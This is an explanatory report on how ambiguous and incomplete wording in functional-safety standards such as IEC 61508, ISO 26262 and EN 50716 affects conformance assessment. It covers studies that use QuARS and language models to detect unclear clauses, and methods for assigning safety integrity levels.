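# Ambiguity and incompleteness in functional-safety standards, and their effect on judging conformance

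## What functional-safety standards require and how conformance is judged

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable systems working correctly. Train signalling, car airbags and the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant all rely on such systems, most of which now contain software. The main standards for developing that software, written by industry committees, are IEC 61508, which any industry can use, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and EN 50716 for railways. A supplier (the organisation that develops the software) must show conformance, meaning that it has met every requirement of the standard that applies to its case. An assessor from outside the project team judges whether it has. Much of that judgement depends on the standard's wording. Many clauses (the numbered statements in a standard) allow more than one reading, and others leave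 out a rule or threshold the reader needs. Two competent assessors can therefore examine the same software and disagree about whether it conforms.

### Why the standards regulate the development process

Hardware can fail at random. A relay contact wears out or a memory cell flips at a moment nobody can predict, though engineers can estimate the rate from large numbers of identical parts. Software does not wear out. If a programmer has written the wrong comparison into a speed check, the check gives the wrong answer every time the same inputs arrive in the same state, and a second computer running a copy of the program gives the same wrong answer. Engineers call a fault of this kind systematic. The definition of "fault" in CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), the text of EN 50716, carries a note to this effect: any fault in software is systematic, while a hardware fault can also be random.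 (CENELEC is the European committee for electrotechnical standards.)

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, and assigns a failure rate to each level. For a function in continuous use, SIL 3 means fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or less than one in about 1,140 years. A hardware engineer can work towards such a figure by adding up the failure rates of components. Software has no equivalent component failure rates, and testing alone cannot demonstrate such a low rate in any reasonable time. To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence, a supplier would need roughly 30 million hours without a failure (three divided by the rate). That would take some 3,400 years on one machine, and the result would hold only for that version of the program under that pattern of use.

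CENELEC acknowledges in the introduction to EN 50716 that nobody knows how to prove that reasonably complex safety-related software is free of faults, especially specification and design faults. Even a mathematical proof that a program matches its specification does not show that the specification is right.

So the committees mostly regulate what a supplier can control and an outsider can check: who does which job, in what order, with which techniques, and what records they leave. They also set some requirements on the product itself. In the abstract of *Road vehicles* (2018), the software part of ISO 26262, ISO separates requirements with a technical focus on the product from requirements on the process, which serve to demonstrate the capability of the organisation. The process requirements assume that disciplined development leaves fewer faults, which is plausible, but no one can confirm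 it from a single project.

How much discipline a supplier needs depends on the integrity level, which is set by a risk analysis of the whole system. The railway standards use SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4, as IEC 61508 does, while ISO 26262 uses automotive safety integrity levels, ASIL A (lowest) to ASIL D. Below these levels, the railway standards have Basic Integrity and ISO 26262 has QM ("quality management"). EN 50716 has tables that rank development techniques for each level, and these determine which techniques the supplier must use. The standard requires one set of techniques at SIL 1 and SIL 2 and another at SIL 3 and SIL 4, so its five grades, including Basic Integrity, have only three sets of required techniques.

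### The family of standards and its current editions

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the parent standard, IEC 61508, in seven parts between 1998 and 2000 and revised it in 2010. Parts 1 to 3 contain the requirements, part 4 the definitions, and parts 5 to 7 guidance and examples. IEC restates the standard's purposes in the scope of the coming third edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). They are to help committees in particular industries write their own standards and to serve suppliers in industries that have none.

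Railway and automotive engineers wrote their own standards. EN 50128 dealt with software for railway signalling and train control, and EN 50657 with software on board trains. EN 50128 has two companion standards. EN 50126 covers hazard analysis and safety requirements for the whole system, and EN 50129 covers electronic signalling systems and sets the form of the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For road vehicles, the first edition of ISO 26262, published in 2011, covered passenger cars of up to 3,500 kilograms, and the 2018 edition covers all road vehicles except mopeds. The railway and automotive standards keep the main ideas of IEC 61508, a lifecycle with defined phases and requirements that rise with risk, but much of the vocabulary and the scales are different, so a finding of conformance under one standard does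 not carry over to another.

CENELEC published EN 50716 in November 2023 to replace EN 50128 and EN 50657, and gave national standards bodies until 30 October 2026 to withdraw the two older standards. By mid-November 2026, a catalogue entry for CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) listed both as withdrawn, with an amendment to EN 50716 in preparation. CENELEC also circulated the voting results for a new edition of EN 50129, CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), on 13 March 2026 and set publication for 14 May. The 2018 edition may not be withdrawn immediately, because the 2024 draft proposed allowing 36 months to withdraw conflicting national standards.

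IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 are further behind. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and a users' group expects publication in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. Until then the 2010 edition applies. ISO confirmed the software part of ISO 26262 in 2024 but has since marked it for revision. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of part 8 for the third edition of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), opened on 14 October 2026. Part 8 covers supporting processes such as change management and the qualification of software components.

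The lists of changes suggest where readers have had trouble. Three of the five changes IEC lists for part 1 are clarifications. One clarifies the difference between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component has achieved, which rates how well its development guards against systematic faults. For part 3, on software, IEC lists clarified requirements on formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking programs), along with new requirements on support tools and regression testing. CENELEC rewrote the organisational clauses of EN 50716 to make them easier to read but left the permitted options broadly unchanged.

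Because editions overlap, a claim of conformance means little unless it names the edition. EN 50716 is not retrospective, and its clause 4.11 lets a project treat software developed to any version of EN 50128 or EN 50657 as conforming. ISO 26262 exempts systems that were already under development when it was published. In the scope of the new EN 50129, CENELEC warns that a partly modified signalling system may no longer conform to any single edition, because the modified parts meet the current edition and the rest meet the previous one.

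### Normative and informative text

A supplier must meet the normative text of a standard, while informative text is only guidance. In EN 50716, the numbered clauses, Annex A (technique tables) and Annex B (roles) are normative, and Annexes C and D are informative. Oddly, a table in Annex A can therefore oblige a supplier to use a technique whose description, in Annex D, is not binding.

In normative text, the standards bodies' drafting convention uses "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. EN 50716 defines 44 terms but not these three words, so a newcomer has to know the convention already. A single clause can also mix them, as clause 6.7.4.1 on software tools does. It first requires ("shall") that tools be selected as part of the development work. The next two sentences recommend ("should") using suitable tools to reduce faults and preferring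 tools whose outputs feed one another. The clause then requires ("shall") a demonstration that the tools are compatible with the needs of the application. On a strict reading, a supplier can ignore the two recommendations and still conform, although an assessor may ask why it did.

### Who decides what

The supplier must prove conformance. A verifier in its project team checks the output of each phase, and a validator in the team checks whether the software meets its requirements. The supplier may not release the software for operation without the validator's authorisation. EN 50716 also requires an assessor from outside the team for every project at SIL 1 or above. Either the supplier or the customer appoints the assessor, who may be an employee of the supplier if the post is organisationally separate from the project. At Basic Integrity, the requirements still apply, but the standard demands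 only the supplier's own checks, without an assessment.

A certification body is an outside organisation that examines a product against a published scheme and issues a certificate. National accreditation bodies check these bodies. Certification is common under IEC 61508, where suppliers sell components for reuse across industries. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article by the consultancy Gofore, describes the TÜV inspection companies as the typical third party for this work.

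A safety authority has the separate job of authorising the system's operation. CENELEC names safety authorities among the intended readers of EN 50129 but defines no approval process for them. How much weight an authority gives to an assessor's report or a certificate therefore depends on the authority and the law it works under.

### A conformance determination, step by step

Suppose a supplier is developing door-control software for a train at SIL 2 under EN 50716. Conformance determination is the process in which someone examines the supplier's evidence and decides whether the supplier has shown conformance. It starts long before the software is finished.

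The assessor writes a Software Assessment Plan that sets the scope, ties the assessment activities to the engineering work, lists the documents to examine, and fixes the form of the final report. The plan also states the pass/fail criteria and how to deal with non-conformities. Clause 6.4.4.5 calls for these criteria but doesn't supply any, so two assessors can adopt different ones.

The supplier keeps a record of its work as evidence of conformance. At the start, it writes plans for quality assurance, verification, validation and configuration management, and names the techniques it has chosen from the standard's tables. It later writes the requirements specification, the design, and test specifications that define in advance what counts as a completed test. It records the testers' names and any failures in the test reports. It must also keep trace links so that a reader can follow a requirement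 such as "doors stay locked above 5 km/h" into the design, the code and the tests.

Clause 4.10 makes "the inspection of documents" the basic method of verifying that a project meets each subclause and has applied its techniques. Other objective evidence, audits and the witnessing of tests are added "where appropriate", but the clause gives no rule for when that is. An assessor who thinks documents suffice can therefore satisfy clause 4.10 without ever visiting the test laboratory. The standard does allow the assessor to go further, with access to all project documents throughout development, the right to attend tests, and the right to ask for more verification and validation work. The assessor must also check how extensively the supplier used a technique, as well as whether it was used at all. If the door project chose static analysis, which examines code without running it, the assessor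 has to find out whether the team analysed every module or only some, and whether it did the analysis properly.

The assessor identifies each non-conformity and judges its impact on the final result. Under clause 4.5, a project conforms only if it shows that it has satisfied each requirement to the defined integrity level, so one missed requirement is enough to fail. But clause 6.4.4.17 has the assessor weigh non-conformities, which makes sense only if some of them are tolerable. An assessor can therefore recommend software for use that does not conform under a strict reading of clause 4.5.

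The rest of clause 4.5 is harder to apply. After the words about satisfying each requirement, it continues: "and therefore the objective of the subclause in question has been met". This could mean that satisfying the requirements is enough to meet the objective, or that the supplier must show separately that the objective has been met. The door project could conform on the first reading but not on the second. At SIL 2 the validator may report to the project manager, since the ban on that arrangement begins at SIL 3. Suppose the project is late and the manager writes the validator's appraisal. The supplier has satisfied every requirement on organisation but has not met one of the subclause's stated objectives, that people who judge safety should be free from pressure by supervisors and from commercial considerations.

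The word "therefore" favours the first reading, which seems the more natural one for clause 4.5 itself. Clause 5.3.2.14 lends some support to the second, at least for the lifecycle and its documents. It requires a project to establish that these meet all the "objectives and requirements" of the standard, which suggests that a project could meet one without the other. The first reading also leaves the objectives with almost no role of their own, which a cautious assessor will dislike.

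The assessor records the determination in a Software Assessment Report, which contains a conclusion, recommendations, a summary of the assessor's work, and a list of non-conformities with a judgement on each. If another railway buys the door software, its assessor does not have to repeat the assessment. That assessor only has to check that the software suits the new use and environment, and that the earlier report found a safety integrity level at least as high as the one now needed. Any interpretation of the standard that the first assessor adopted is then carried over to the new project.

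### What legal weight a standard has

By default a standard binds only those who have agreed to it, usually in a contract. Legislation can change that by degrees.

In the European Union the middle degree is the harmonised standard. Once the European Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product conforming to the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. A supplier may generally take another route, but must then show for itself that the product meets those requirements. The Commission restates the rule for railways in its *Décision d'exécution (UE) 2026/803 de la Commission* (2026), an implementing decision of 10 April 2026. The decision lists both parts of EN 50126 with their 2024 amendments, and the catalogue entry for EN 50716 marks that standard as harmonised too, under the EU directive on railway interoperability.

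The presumption covers only what the standard covers, and the Commission checks for gaps. In the same decision, it listed six standards with restrictions. One, on train axles, contains nothing on axle traceability, which the law requires. Another, on boarding steps, has an annex whose content the Commission found insufficient. None of the six is about functional safety, but they show that the Commission can find a standard incomplete and limit its legal effect accordingly. Ambiguity is harder to handle this way, because the presumption may apply to a supplier under one reading of a clause but not another.

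According to Gofore, IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, though suppliers use it widely for complex and critical systems. They use it because customers ask for it.

China, by contrast, has recently made conformance evidence compulsory for some vehicle systems. 董 (2026) reported in November, in *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考*, that three mandatory national standards, on automatic emergency braking, combined driver assistance and automated driving, now cite the GB/T 34590 series on functional safety. Each has a normative annex that requires a review of functional-safety documents. Such documents were previously recommended and customary in the industry, but a vehicle now needs them for market access, alongside track and road tests. Xi Wenxia, a chip-safety specialist whom 董 quotes, says they are needed because driving a car cannot reproduce most of the ways a chip can fail internally,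 so good test results do not show that the car would stay safe if a chip failed.

### Conforming and being safe to use

Conformance is judged by comparing a supplier's work with the text of a standard. Safety, in the railway definition, is "freedom from unacceptable risk", and risk depends on the train, the line and the people on board as much as on the software. CENELEC's definition of assessment covers both conformance and safety. The assessor determines whether the software meets the specified requirements, and separately judges whether it is fit for its intended purpose.

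Software can conform to a standard without being safe. It may conform even though the hazard analysis behind its requirements missed a hazard, because EN 50716 starts from those requirements and the analysis falls under EN 50126. It may also conform and be open to attack, since CENELEC covers cybersecurity in other standards. ISO excludes a system's nominal performance from ISO 26262, so a car's camera can work as designed and fail to detect a pedestrian against a low sun without raising a question of conformance. Conversely, a program with too little documentation may be sound, but an assessor would still have to find that its supplier had not shown conformance.

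A company that makes chips for general use usually does not know which car a chip will end up in, so it develops the chip on assumptions that it lists in a safety manual. In an example that engineers at the Chinese chip maker Novosense gave 董, one listed assumption is that the surrounding system includes an external watchdog, a separate circuit that monitors the chip. The project relies on the chip's internal watchdog instead. The chip maker's calculated fault figures then no longer hold in that car, even though neither the chip nor its documents have changed since the chip maker showed conformance.

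## Reading a clause: kinds of unclear wording and how common they are

An assessor and a supplier must agree on what a clause requires before the assessor can judge the supplier's evidence against it. According to *ImReq* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking requirements, the international requirements-engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 counts a requirement as unambiguous only if it "admits only one interpretation". EN 50128 likewise required suppliers to write requirements that were clear, precise and unequivocal. Many clauses in the functional-safety standards would not meet these criteria themselves. They are unclear in different ways, and a check that finds one kind of fault can miss another.

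### Telling the faults apart

A clause is ambiguous when it can be read in two or more distinct ways. In ISO 26262, "requirements verification" can mean checking that the requirements are correct and complete, or checking that the finished software meets them. A supplier who reads it as a check on the software will produce test reports, which won't satisfy an assessor who reads it as a check on the requirements and asks for review records.

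Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) add in *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* that wording is ambiguous only if a reader who knows the context can still interpret it in several ways. Without this condition, nearly every English sentence would count. They borrow an example about a water tank, in which the software must shut off the pumps if the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level could be the mean, median, root mean square or minimum over the four seconds. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that they had made a choice. With large, fast waves in the tank, the water could then be dangerously high without triggering the shut-off.

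Asking a single reader whether a sentence is ambiguous achieves little, because people who misread a sentence rarely know it. According to Kamsties and colleagues, the most effective test is to give the text to several people separately, ask each for an interpretation, and compare the answers. An assessor could ask each reader what evidence would satisfy the clause. The method is practical only for small sets of requirements, so it suits the dozen clauses most important to a project rather than a whole standard.

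Vague wording has one meaning but doesn't settle exactly which cases it covers. Ferrari, Fusani and Gnesi (2017), in *Are Standards an Ambiguity-Free Reference for Product Validation?*, examined clauses of railway standards for such wording. EN 50128, for example, uses the phrase "relevant combinations" without a rule for what makes a combination relevant. Suppose the door-control project applies the phrase to test inputs, and the software has four inputs with three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. Any assessor would accept a test of all 81 and reject a test of one, but two competent assessors may disagree about a test of 30.

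Another example is "similar automatic translation", which EN 50128 mentions alongside automatic code generation. A tool that turns a design model into C code clearly counts, but a script that turns a spreadsheet of door timings into a data file only might. An assessor can test for vagueness by changing a case step by step, from one the clause clearly covers to one it clearly doesn't. If readers agree about the cases at both ends but disagree about those in the middle, the wording is vague, and rereading it will not settle the disagreement.

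The word "functions" in EN 50128 is underspecified, because it names a class of things and the text doesn't specify which members it covers. A programmer may take it to mean routines in the code, and a systems engineer may take it to mean things the train does, such as keeping the doors locked above 5 km/h. The door system might perform six of the engineer's functions and contain four hundred routines. A reader can test for this problem by putting "system" or "software" in front of the noun and seeing whether the amount of work changes. One could equally call the word ambiguous, and the choice of label matters little.

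An incomplete clause lacks a rule, definition or criterion that the reader needs. Clause 6.4.4.5 of EN 50716, discussed earlier, calls for pass/fail criteria but supplies none. Such omissions are hard to find by reading because no particular word signals them. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, offer a test from their work on 5G mobile network standards. They take a situation that can occur, in which a message *m* arrives while the equipment is in state *s*, and count the next states that the specification allows. If there is one, the specification determines the outcome. If there are none, the specification has a "gap", and writing the missing rule repairs it. If there are two or more, it has a "fork", and narrowing the rule or making the choice explicit repairs it. An assessor can apply the same test to conformance by taking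 a particular piece of evidence as the situation and counting the verdicts that the clause allows.

Clauses can also conflict, as clauses 4.5 and 6.4.4.17 of EN 50716 do over whether an assessor may tolerate a missed requirement. A reader can test for inconsistency by looking for a project that would pass under one clause and fail under the other. For these two clauses, a door project with one minor document missing would be an example.

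Conflicts are more likely when different people write different parts of a standard. Independent international working groups wrote the parts of ISO 26262, and a committee volunteer writing in Semiconductor Engineering's *Learning ISO 26262* calls the resulting inconsistencies inevitable. The groups tried to fix some of them for the 2018 edition, including mismatches between clauses and diagrams within a single part. Some apparent conflicts disappear once the reader checks which passage is normative. The same writer regularly meets customers who insist on following part 11, which covers semiconductors, to the letter. The writer has to explain that part 11 contains guidance and examples, and that the requirements are in earlier parts.

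### Freedom left on purpose

Some wording is deliberately left open, which is not a defect. EN 50716, for example, lets either the supplier or the customer appoint the assessor. The sign of deliberate freedom is that the text gives someone the choice, by using "may", naming who decides, or calling for a recorded reason.

Without such a sign, intent is hard to establish. Kamsties and colleagues count a requirement as ambiguous whether or not its author meant it to be, because an inspector finds it difficult, if not impossible, to tell. An assessor who suspects that a committee left a clause open deliberately usually has no way to check. The committee's drafts and review comments might settle the matter, but they are confidential to the working groups and authorised reviewers, as Fusani, Lami and Merola (2025) explain in *Exploring the Use of Automatic Linguistic Analysis to Improve Standards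 Development*.

The committee volunteer in Semiconductor Engineering defends leaving things open, saying that ISO 26262 is a voluntary standard and that its committees avoid being too prescriptive so that companies can innovate and differentiate their products. The argument has some force, because a single text has to serve makers of both chips and whole cars, and it has to last. Seven years passed between the first and second editions of ISO 26262, and the third is still a draft eight years later. If a clause named one exact method, a supplier with a better one might have to wait most of a decade to use it.

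In the same article, the writer reports spending a good deal of time debating interpretation, mostly with customers who are fairly new to the standard. Most of these debates end in agreement. Over the years the writer has built a cross-referenced set of notes on ambiguities, holes and "collective interpretation", which began as spreadsheets and is now a database. Many questions now have an answer that the industry accepts but the standard does not contain. One is what a supplier owes its customer for a chip design developed without knowledge of the car it will go into. This is convenient for people who have worked with the standard for years but awkward for everyone else, including a new assessor.

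Open wording may also require more skill from whoever judges the result. *Towards Assessing Necessary Competence* (Holloway and Johnson, 2014) treats as unproven the common claim that regulators need greater competence under non-prescriptive standards than under prescriptive ones, and sketches a series of experiments to test it. The claim is plausible, since assessors have to work out any answers they cannot look up.

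Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, instead hold that an assessor should be able to determine compliance objectively. An assessor can't do this for a clause left open on purpose unless someone sets the criterion elsewhere, for instance in the assessment plan. Fusani (2014), in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, argued that a declaration of conformance does not by itself show that a product is fit for safe use. A buyer also learns less from the declaration when there are more ways to conform.

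Intended ambiguity is easier to defend when a clause concerns the choice of a method, since a new technique may well turn out to be better. The defence hardly applies to the meaning of a term, because suppliers gain no room to innovate when "requirements verification" has two senses.

### How QuARS flags a sentence

To measure how much unclear wording the standards contain, researchers needed a faster method than asking several readers about every clause. Most used QuARS (Quality Analyzer for Requirements Specifications), a program developed at Italy's National Research Council (CNR) that checks a document sentence by sentence and flags wording that often causes problems. Lami (2005), in *QuARS*, defines the program's categories, which come from a study of industrial requirements documents.

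| Category | What QuARS looks for | Examples | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | words without a measurable meaning | adequate, significant, easy | word list |
| Subjectivity | words that leave a judgement to the reader | similar, take into account | word list |
| Optionality | words that make part of the sentence optional | if appropriate, if needed | word list |
| Weakness | weak verbs | may, might, could | word list |
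| Implicity | a subject or object that only points at something | this, it, the previous | grammar |
| Underspecification | a class of things with no modifier | testing, access, flow | grammar |
| Multiplicity | several main verbs, subjects or objects | two duties joined by "and" | grammar |

For the categories marked "grammar", QuARS uses a parser, a program that identifies the subject, verb and object of each sentence. The parser analyses about 85% of sentences correctly, so some flags come from parsing errors. QuARS also calculates a readability score from the length of words and sentences. A score of 10 is normal for an easy technical document, and a document that scores above 15 is hard to read.

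Lami designed these categories for requirements on a product, and they don't all suit a standard. Weakness fits worst, because QuARS flags the word "may" even when a standard uses it properly to give permission. Multiplicity is especially important in a standard. If a sentence contains two duties and the supplier has fulfilled only one, the assessor has to decide whether that is one requirement half met or two requirements of which one failed.

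Lami defines a false positive as a sentence that QuARS flags as defective but the user considers acceptable. Users can mark a flag as a false positive, and QuARS then hides it. They can also edit the word lists. Because false positives depend on the user's judgment, two people reviewing the same results could end up with different counts.

QuARS does not score consistency or completeness, because both depend on what sentences mean. For these faults, it can only collect all the sentences on one topic for a person to check. In an industrial document that Lami describes, two of the nine sentences about security were outside the section on safety and security, so a reviewer who read only that section would have missed them. The counts that follow therefore leave out incomplete and inconsistent clauses, and probably most ambiguities too. In one requirements document that Kamsties and colleagues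 mention, readers reported 4 ambiguities of language and 54 that only someone who knew the project could see.

### The counts

Ferrari and colleagues ran the analysis on EN 50128:2011. For comparison, they also ran it on a text from the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) that specifies how a train-control system behaves. Fusani and colleagues later applied QuARS to drafts of six functional-safety standards, whose names they keep confidential.

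| Flag | EN 50128:2011 (624 sentences) | ERTMS text (645 sentences) | Six drafts (3,154 sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 141 (23%) | 86 (13%) | 29% |
| Multiple statements | 253 (41%) | 105 (16%) | 72% |
| Underspecified | 115 (18%) | 11 (2%) | 13% |

The two railway texts are almost the same length, but EN 50128 has more flags in every row and about ten times as many for underspecification. Much of this difference comes from the subject matter rather than from careless drafting. ERTMS sentences describe particular messages or braking curves, while EN 50128 is a development standard and needs general nouns such as "testing" and "functions" because it has to cover any railway software.

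The raw counts also overstate the problem, since 40 to 50% of flags are false positives. Removing that share from the 141 vague sentences leaves about 70 to 85, which is 11 to 14% of the standard, or roughly one sentence in eight. EN 50128 is still vaguer than the ERTMS text, even when its lower figure (11%) is compared with the higher figure for ERTMS (52 sentences, or 8%). The same correction is probably too small for multiple statements, since Fusani and colleagues attribute the 72% in their drafts to an excessive share of false positives in that category.

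Two earlier studies looked across industries. In *An approach to ambiguity analysis in safety-related standards*, Biscoglio, Coco and colleagues (2010) used a sentence-processing tool to measure the quality of expression in well-known safety standards for several kinds of software. They started from the premise that natural-language clauses risk being ambiguous, vague or subjective even when a standard's main concern is people's safety. In *Reducing textual ambiguity risk in high-impact standards*, Biscoglio and Fusani (2013) inspected five safety-related standards automatically and thought the results could yield useful advice for the committees. The counts for the six drafts also suggest that the problem is wider than one railway standard. But nearly all of this evidence comes from one CNR institute in Pisa, which also developed the tool, so an independent count using another method would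 be useful.

### Why a flag is not yet a dispute

One of those 70 to 85 vague sentences causes trouble only if the clause applies to the project, the supplier and the assessor read it differently, and the difference affects the verdict. A supplier and an assessor who share the same industry habits may read it the same way. Clause 4.10 of EN 50716, for example, adds the witnessing of tests to document inspection "where appropriate", a phrase that QuARS would probably flag. The phrase does no harm if the assessor of the door software attends the tests anyway and the supplier doesn't object.

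Dang and colleagues apply similar filters to 5G standards. They set aside an open rule if the equipment can never reach the situation it concerns, or if every permitted reading leads to the same behaviour. The rules that remain can cause serious problems. For example, when a valid command to release data sessions contained one out-of-date session number, one implementation closed a single session, while another cut off the device's whole connection.

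No one has run a comparable filter on the flagged sentences of EN 50128. Ferrari and colleagues report real cases of interpretation problems from industry, which prove that disputes occur but not how often. A dispute can also start from a sentence that no tool has flagged. None of the example words in Lami's categories would catch "requirements verification".

### Do expert reviewers object to the same sentences?

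Experts who review a draft standard might be expected to comment on the sentences QuARS flags, if the wording it finds really confuses people. Biscoglio, Fusani and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing results of natural language disambiguation tools with reports of manual reviews*, set out to check this on railway safety standards, using confidential comments by international experts. The work had only started, and they were still outlining how to measure agreement between the tool and the reviewers.

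In a 2025 study, Fusani and colleagues linked each of the 3,154 draft sentences to the reviewers' comments by line number, then calculated QuARS flags per word and comments per word. QuARS flagged 86% of the sentences for at least one reason, and reviewers commented on 27%. Flags per word did not correlate significantly with comments per word.

Fusani and colleagues conclude that QuARS complements the reviewers by finding problems they miss. That may be right, but the result is equally consistent with QuARS flagging many sentences that are clear. It flags 86% of all sentences, so it barely distinguishes one from another, and the reviewers may have passed over most of the flagged sentences because nothing was wrong with them. To tell which explanation is right, people would need to examine the sentences that QuARS flagged and the reviewers passed over, and judge how many are unclear.

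The comments are an imperfect measure too, because reviewers object to technical content as well as language. Reviewers are also specialists, so they may overlook a phrase that would puzzle a newcomer.

The same study also trained a simple classifier to predict whether reviewers would comment on a sentence, using its frequent words and ignoring grammar. The classifier picked out 114 of the 923 sentences held back for testing, and reviewers had commented on 64 of those (56%). Random picking would have given about 28%, the share of all test sentences with comments. The classifier missed the other 197 sentences that reviewers had commented on, about three-quarters of the total. Fusani and colleagues consider the dataset too small to generalise from.

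### Language models as readers of standards

Word lists cannot detect a missing rule or a term used in two senses. Language models can at least be tried on both problems, and several groups tested them in 2026, mostly on texts similar to functional-safety standards rather than the standards themselves.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, planted 7,306 errors in 488 Chinese national standards, about 15 in each. An error counted as found only if the reviewer named its section, category and exact type. A group of two experts and three trained graduate students found 83%. The best of 14 models working alone, GPT-5.6-sol, found 52%. Models did well on document structure and scope, with best scores of 76% and 82%, but much worse on the matters that decide conformance. No model found more than 42% of the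 errors where "shall", "should" or "may" gave a provision the wrong strength, or more than 26% of those where the use of a term departed from its definition.

Wang and colleagues then divided the work among several specialised agents, added rule-based scanning, and merged and checked the results. This raised the best score to 73%. However, the planted errors all broke written drafting rules and had known answers, so they were easier to find than a phrase whose second meaning a whole committee has missed.

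Dang and colleagues gave two leading models entire 5G specifications and let them search freely. Of the 530 findings, 244 were genuine, but 185 mislabelled intended ambiguity, where the standard grants freedom on purpose, as a failure to specify. One model flagged a rule about priorities as underspecified even though its output included the clause that leaves the matter to the network operator.

Results improved greatly when Dang and colleagues restricted the task. Their tool gives a model narrow questions about one step of a procedure at a time, and an ordinary program then checks whether the possible readings lead to different behaviour. Experts supported 185 of the 197 findings it produced with one small model. Of the 145 they accepted unanimously, 105 were forks (loose rules) and 40 were gaps (missing rules). Applying this method to functional-safety standards would require some substitute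 for the program's comparison, perhaps two assessors who judge the same file separately.

Studies of ordinary engineering requirements reach similar conclusions. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic with those of experts. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the issues experts had identified and wrongly flagged 11%. The models almost always missed requirements that were unnecessary or incorrect, and newer models were not reliably better than older ones. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), which studied requirements for writing code, reports that only about half of the requirements that models flagged as ambiguous were in fact ambiguous. That is close to the performance of QuARS, although the models tested included some as old as Claude 3.5.

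Other researchers use a language model to apply a clause instead of criticising it. *ArgRE* (2026) describes a system that does this for ISO 26262 part 3. For each applicable clause, the system asks the model whether at least one of a project's requirements satisfies it. The model returns yes or no with a reason, and the system reports the percentage of clauses covered. If a clause has two readings, the answer has to rest on one of them, and the percentage doesn't show that there was a choice. Kamsties and colleagues warned in 2001 about language tools that apply a default interpretation, because the user then has to find the ambiguity that the tool has hidden.

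## Deciding which integrity level a function needs

An integrity level applies to a function, such as closing the inlet valve when a fuel tank is nearly full, and depends on how dangerous a failure of that function would be. Analysts have to set it before most of the development work begins. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 have different procedures for this, but both require analysts to estimate things they usually can't look up. When researchers gave several analysts the same hazard, the analysts' answers were often one or two levels apart.

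### From tolerable risk to a SIL

Under IEC 61508, analysts first estimate how often an accident would happen without the safety function, then decide what frequency is tolerable. The first frequency divided by the second is the required risk reduction. If an overflowing tank would kill someone once in 100 years, and the tolerable frequency is once in 50,000 years, the risk has to fall by a factor of 500. If the shut-off function is the only protection, it may fail on no more than one demand in 500, which is in the SIL 2 band.

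| SIL | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Risk reduction factor | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The low-demand figures apply to functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly figures apply to functions needed more often or all the time, such as a train's speed check. A year has 8,760 hours, close to 10,000, so for a function needed about once a year both columns give roughly the same SIL.

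Using the wrong column can change the required SIL. Suppose a function is needed ten times a year and the tolerable accident rate is 0.005 a year. An analyst who treats it as low demand divides 0.005 by ten, gets a failure probability of 0.0005, and specifies SIL 3. But if the function fails dangerously and nobody notices, the next demand, about a month later, will cause an accident. The accident rate is therefore about the same as the dangerous failure rate, so the tolerable failure rate is also about 0.005 a year, which is roughly 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or SIL 2.

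IEC 61508 doesn't fix the tolerable frequency, which comes from law, industry guidance or company policy. For an accident that could kill N people, guidance from IGEM, Britain's Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers, sets the maximum tolerable frequency at 10⁻²/N a year and the broadly acceptable frequency at 10⁻⁴/N a year. For an accident that could kill 50, these are once in 5,000 years and once in 500,000 years. The factor of 100 between them equals two SILs, so analysts have to know which one they are aiming at. According to a note in the guidance, the figure has "no specific provenance", although it agrees with one published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

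### Methods for working out the reduction

Part 3 of IEC 61511, the process-industry version of IEC 61508, describes seven ways to estimate the required risk reduction. All seven are in informative annexes, so none is binding.

A risk graph is a decision tree. The one in ISO 13849-1, a machinery standard, has three questions with two answers each: whether the injury would be slight or irreversible, whether people are exposed seldom or often, and whether they could avoid the harm. The eight paths lead to performance levels *a* to *e*, the standard's counterpart to SILs. A calibrated risk graph attaches numbers to the answers, so that "seldom" might mean less than a tenth of the working day. Without calibration, each analyst must decide what "seldom" means.

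Layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) uses numbers throughout. The analysts add up the frequencies of the events that could start the accident, then multiply by the probabilities that each existing safeguard fails and that the circumstances are bad enough to cause a death. They compare the result with the target. A fully quantified analysis makes the same comparison but calculates the frequencies in more detail, using fault trees or event trees.

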